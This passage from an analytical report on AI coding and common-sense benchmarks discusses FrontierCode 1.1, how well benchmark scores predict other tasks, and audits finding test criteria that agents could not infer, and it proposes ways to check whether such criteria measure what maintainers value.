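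Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results, because it makes SWE-2, one of the models in the table. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opens with the model's score on FrontierCode 1.1. However, SWE-2 dropped from third place to sixth on the new version. There is also little sign that Cognition had merely tuned the model to the old version. SWE-2 is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, and its lead over that model was 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one.

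Outsiders can't easily check the criteria, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page has the label "Not enough info". METR's results suggest that Cognition could check the criteria by showing passing and failing solutions to other maintainers of the same projects. If a second maintainer disagreed as often as METR's reviewers disagreed with past merges, some of the blockers would be one person's preferences.

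### Whether a better test is a better predictor

FrontierCode resembles code review more closely than a fully specified test does, but that doesn't prove it predicts usefulness better. Cognition contrasts it with Terminal-Bench 4.0, where one prompt tells the agent how much faster its program must be to pass. Yet the two benchmarks ranked models similarly. When Cognition announced SWE-2, it published scores for seven models on both FrontierCode 1.1 and Terminal-Bench 4, and the rank correlation between them is about 0.82. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came first and second on both. With so few models, three of them closely related, the correlation is only a rough guide.

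Outside programming, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested whether scores on four common-sense benchmarks predict performance on other tasks. In WinoGrande, for example, the solver identifies what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to, and in HellaSwag, the solver chooses a plausible continuation of an everyday situation. All four require knowledge that the question leaves out. Researchers, including Gevers and Daelemans for WinoGrande, had also made a revised version of each benchmark by removing faulty questions or rewording the text.

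Gevers and Daelemans ran 23 open models on both versions and on eight further tasks that call for social, pragmatic or physical inference. The common-sense scores were useful for predicting only a few of these tasks. They worked best for False Beliefs, which is about what a person in a story wrongly believes, and TRIP, which is about the physical consequences of actions. When they predicted results for model families they had left out of the calculation, adding the common-sense scores explained 48% of the variation in accuracy on False Beliefs and 45% on TRIP. Without those scores, predictions based on the models' size and results on unrelated benchmarks were close to useless for TRIP and worse than guessing the average for False Beliefs.

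On the other tasks, the predictions were poor or depended on how the researchers scored the task. On implicature, the unstated meaning that Grice studied, some correlations were negative, so models with more apparent common sense tended to do worse. A benchmark of social knowledge did not reliably predict performance on social tasks better than one about physical objects. Gevers and Daelemans suspect that False Beliefs and TRIP were easier to predict partly because they resemble the benchmarks.

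The revised benchmarks predicted no better than the originals. In the clearest case, rewording WinoGrande lowered its correlation with False Beliefs from 0.88 to 0.35. Most of the revisions kept the models in nearly the same order, so their predictions could not improve much.

These results have limited bearing on real work. The eight tasks are small multiple-choice tests of 31 to about 200 questions each, and the models are mostly much weaker than current ones. Both versions of each benchmark leave the necessary knowledge unstated, so the comparison is about faulty questions rather than missing requirements.

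A similar limit probably applies to arbitrary criteria in coding benchmarks. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) audited SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with chains of dependent tasks, and found that 25 of its 98 graded milestones had a test that depended on a name or path no agent could infer. Groups of tests with this fault failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar groups without it. But removing the affected tests hardly changed the ranking of the agents, and repairing Terminal-Bench 2 had also left its ranking almost unchanged. Two versions of a benchmark that rank models in the same order will predict any other ranking equally well, so removing arbitrary criteria may make scores more accurate without making the ranking more informative.

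Criteria that models can infer could be different, because meeting them may be part of the skill that users need. Researchers could check this by giving the same models a test with and without these criteria stated, then seeing which version better predicts how often maintainers merge the models' other work. Ingold and colleagues used a similar design with job applicants, but their sample was far larger than the number of independent models.

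Researchers could get more data by comparing patches instead of models. They could divide a task's hidden tests into those that check stated requirements and those that check inferable ones. Maintainers who had not written or seen the tests would then say which of the patches that passed the first group they would merge. If they chose patches that also passed the second group no more often than patches that failed it, the inferable criteria would be making the task harder without measuring anything the maintainers cared about.
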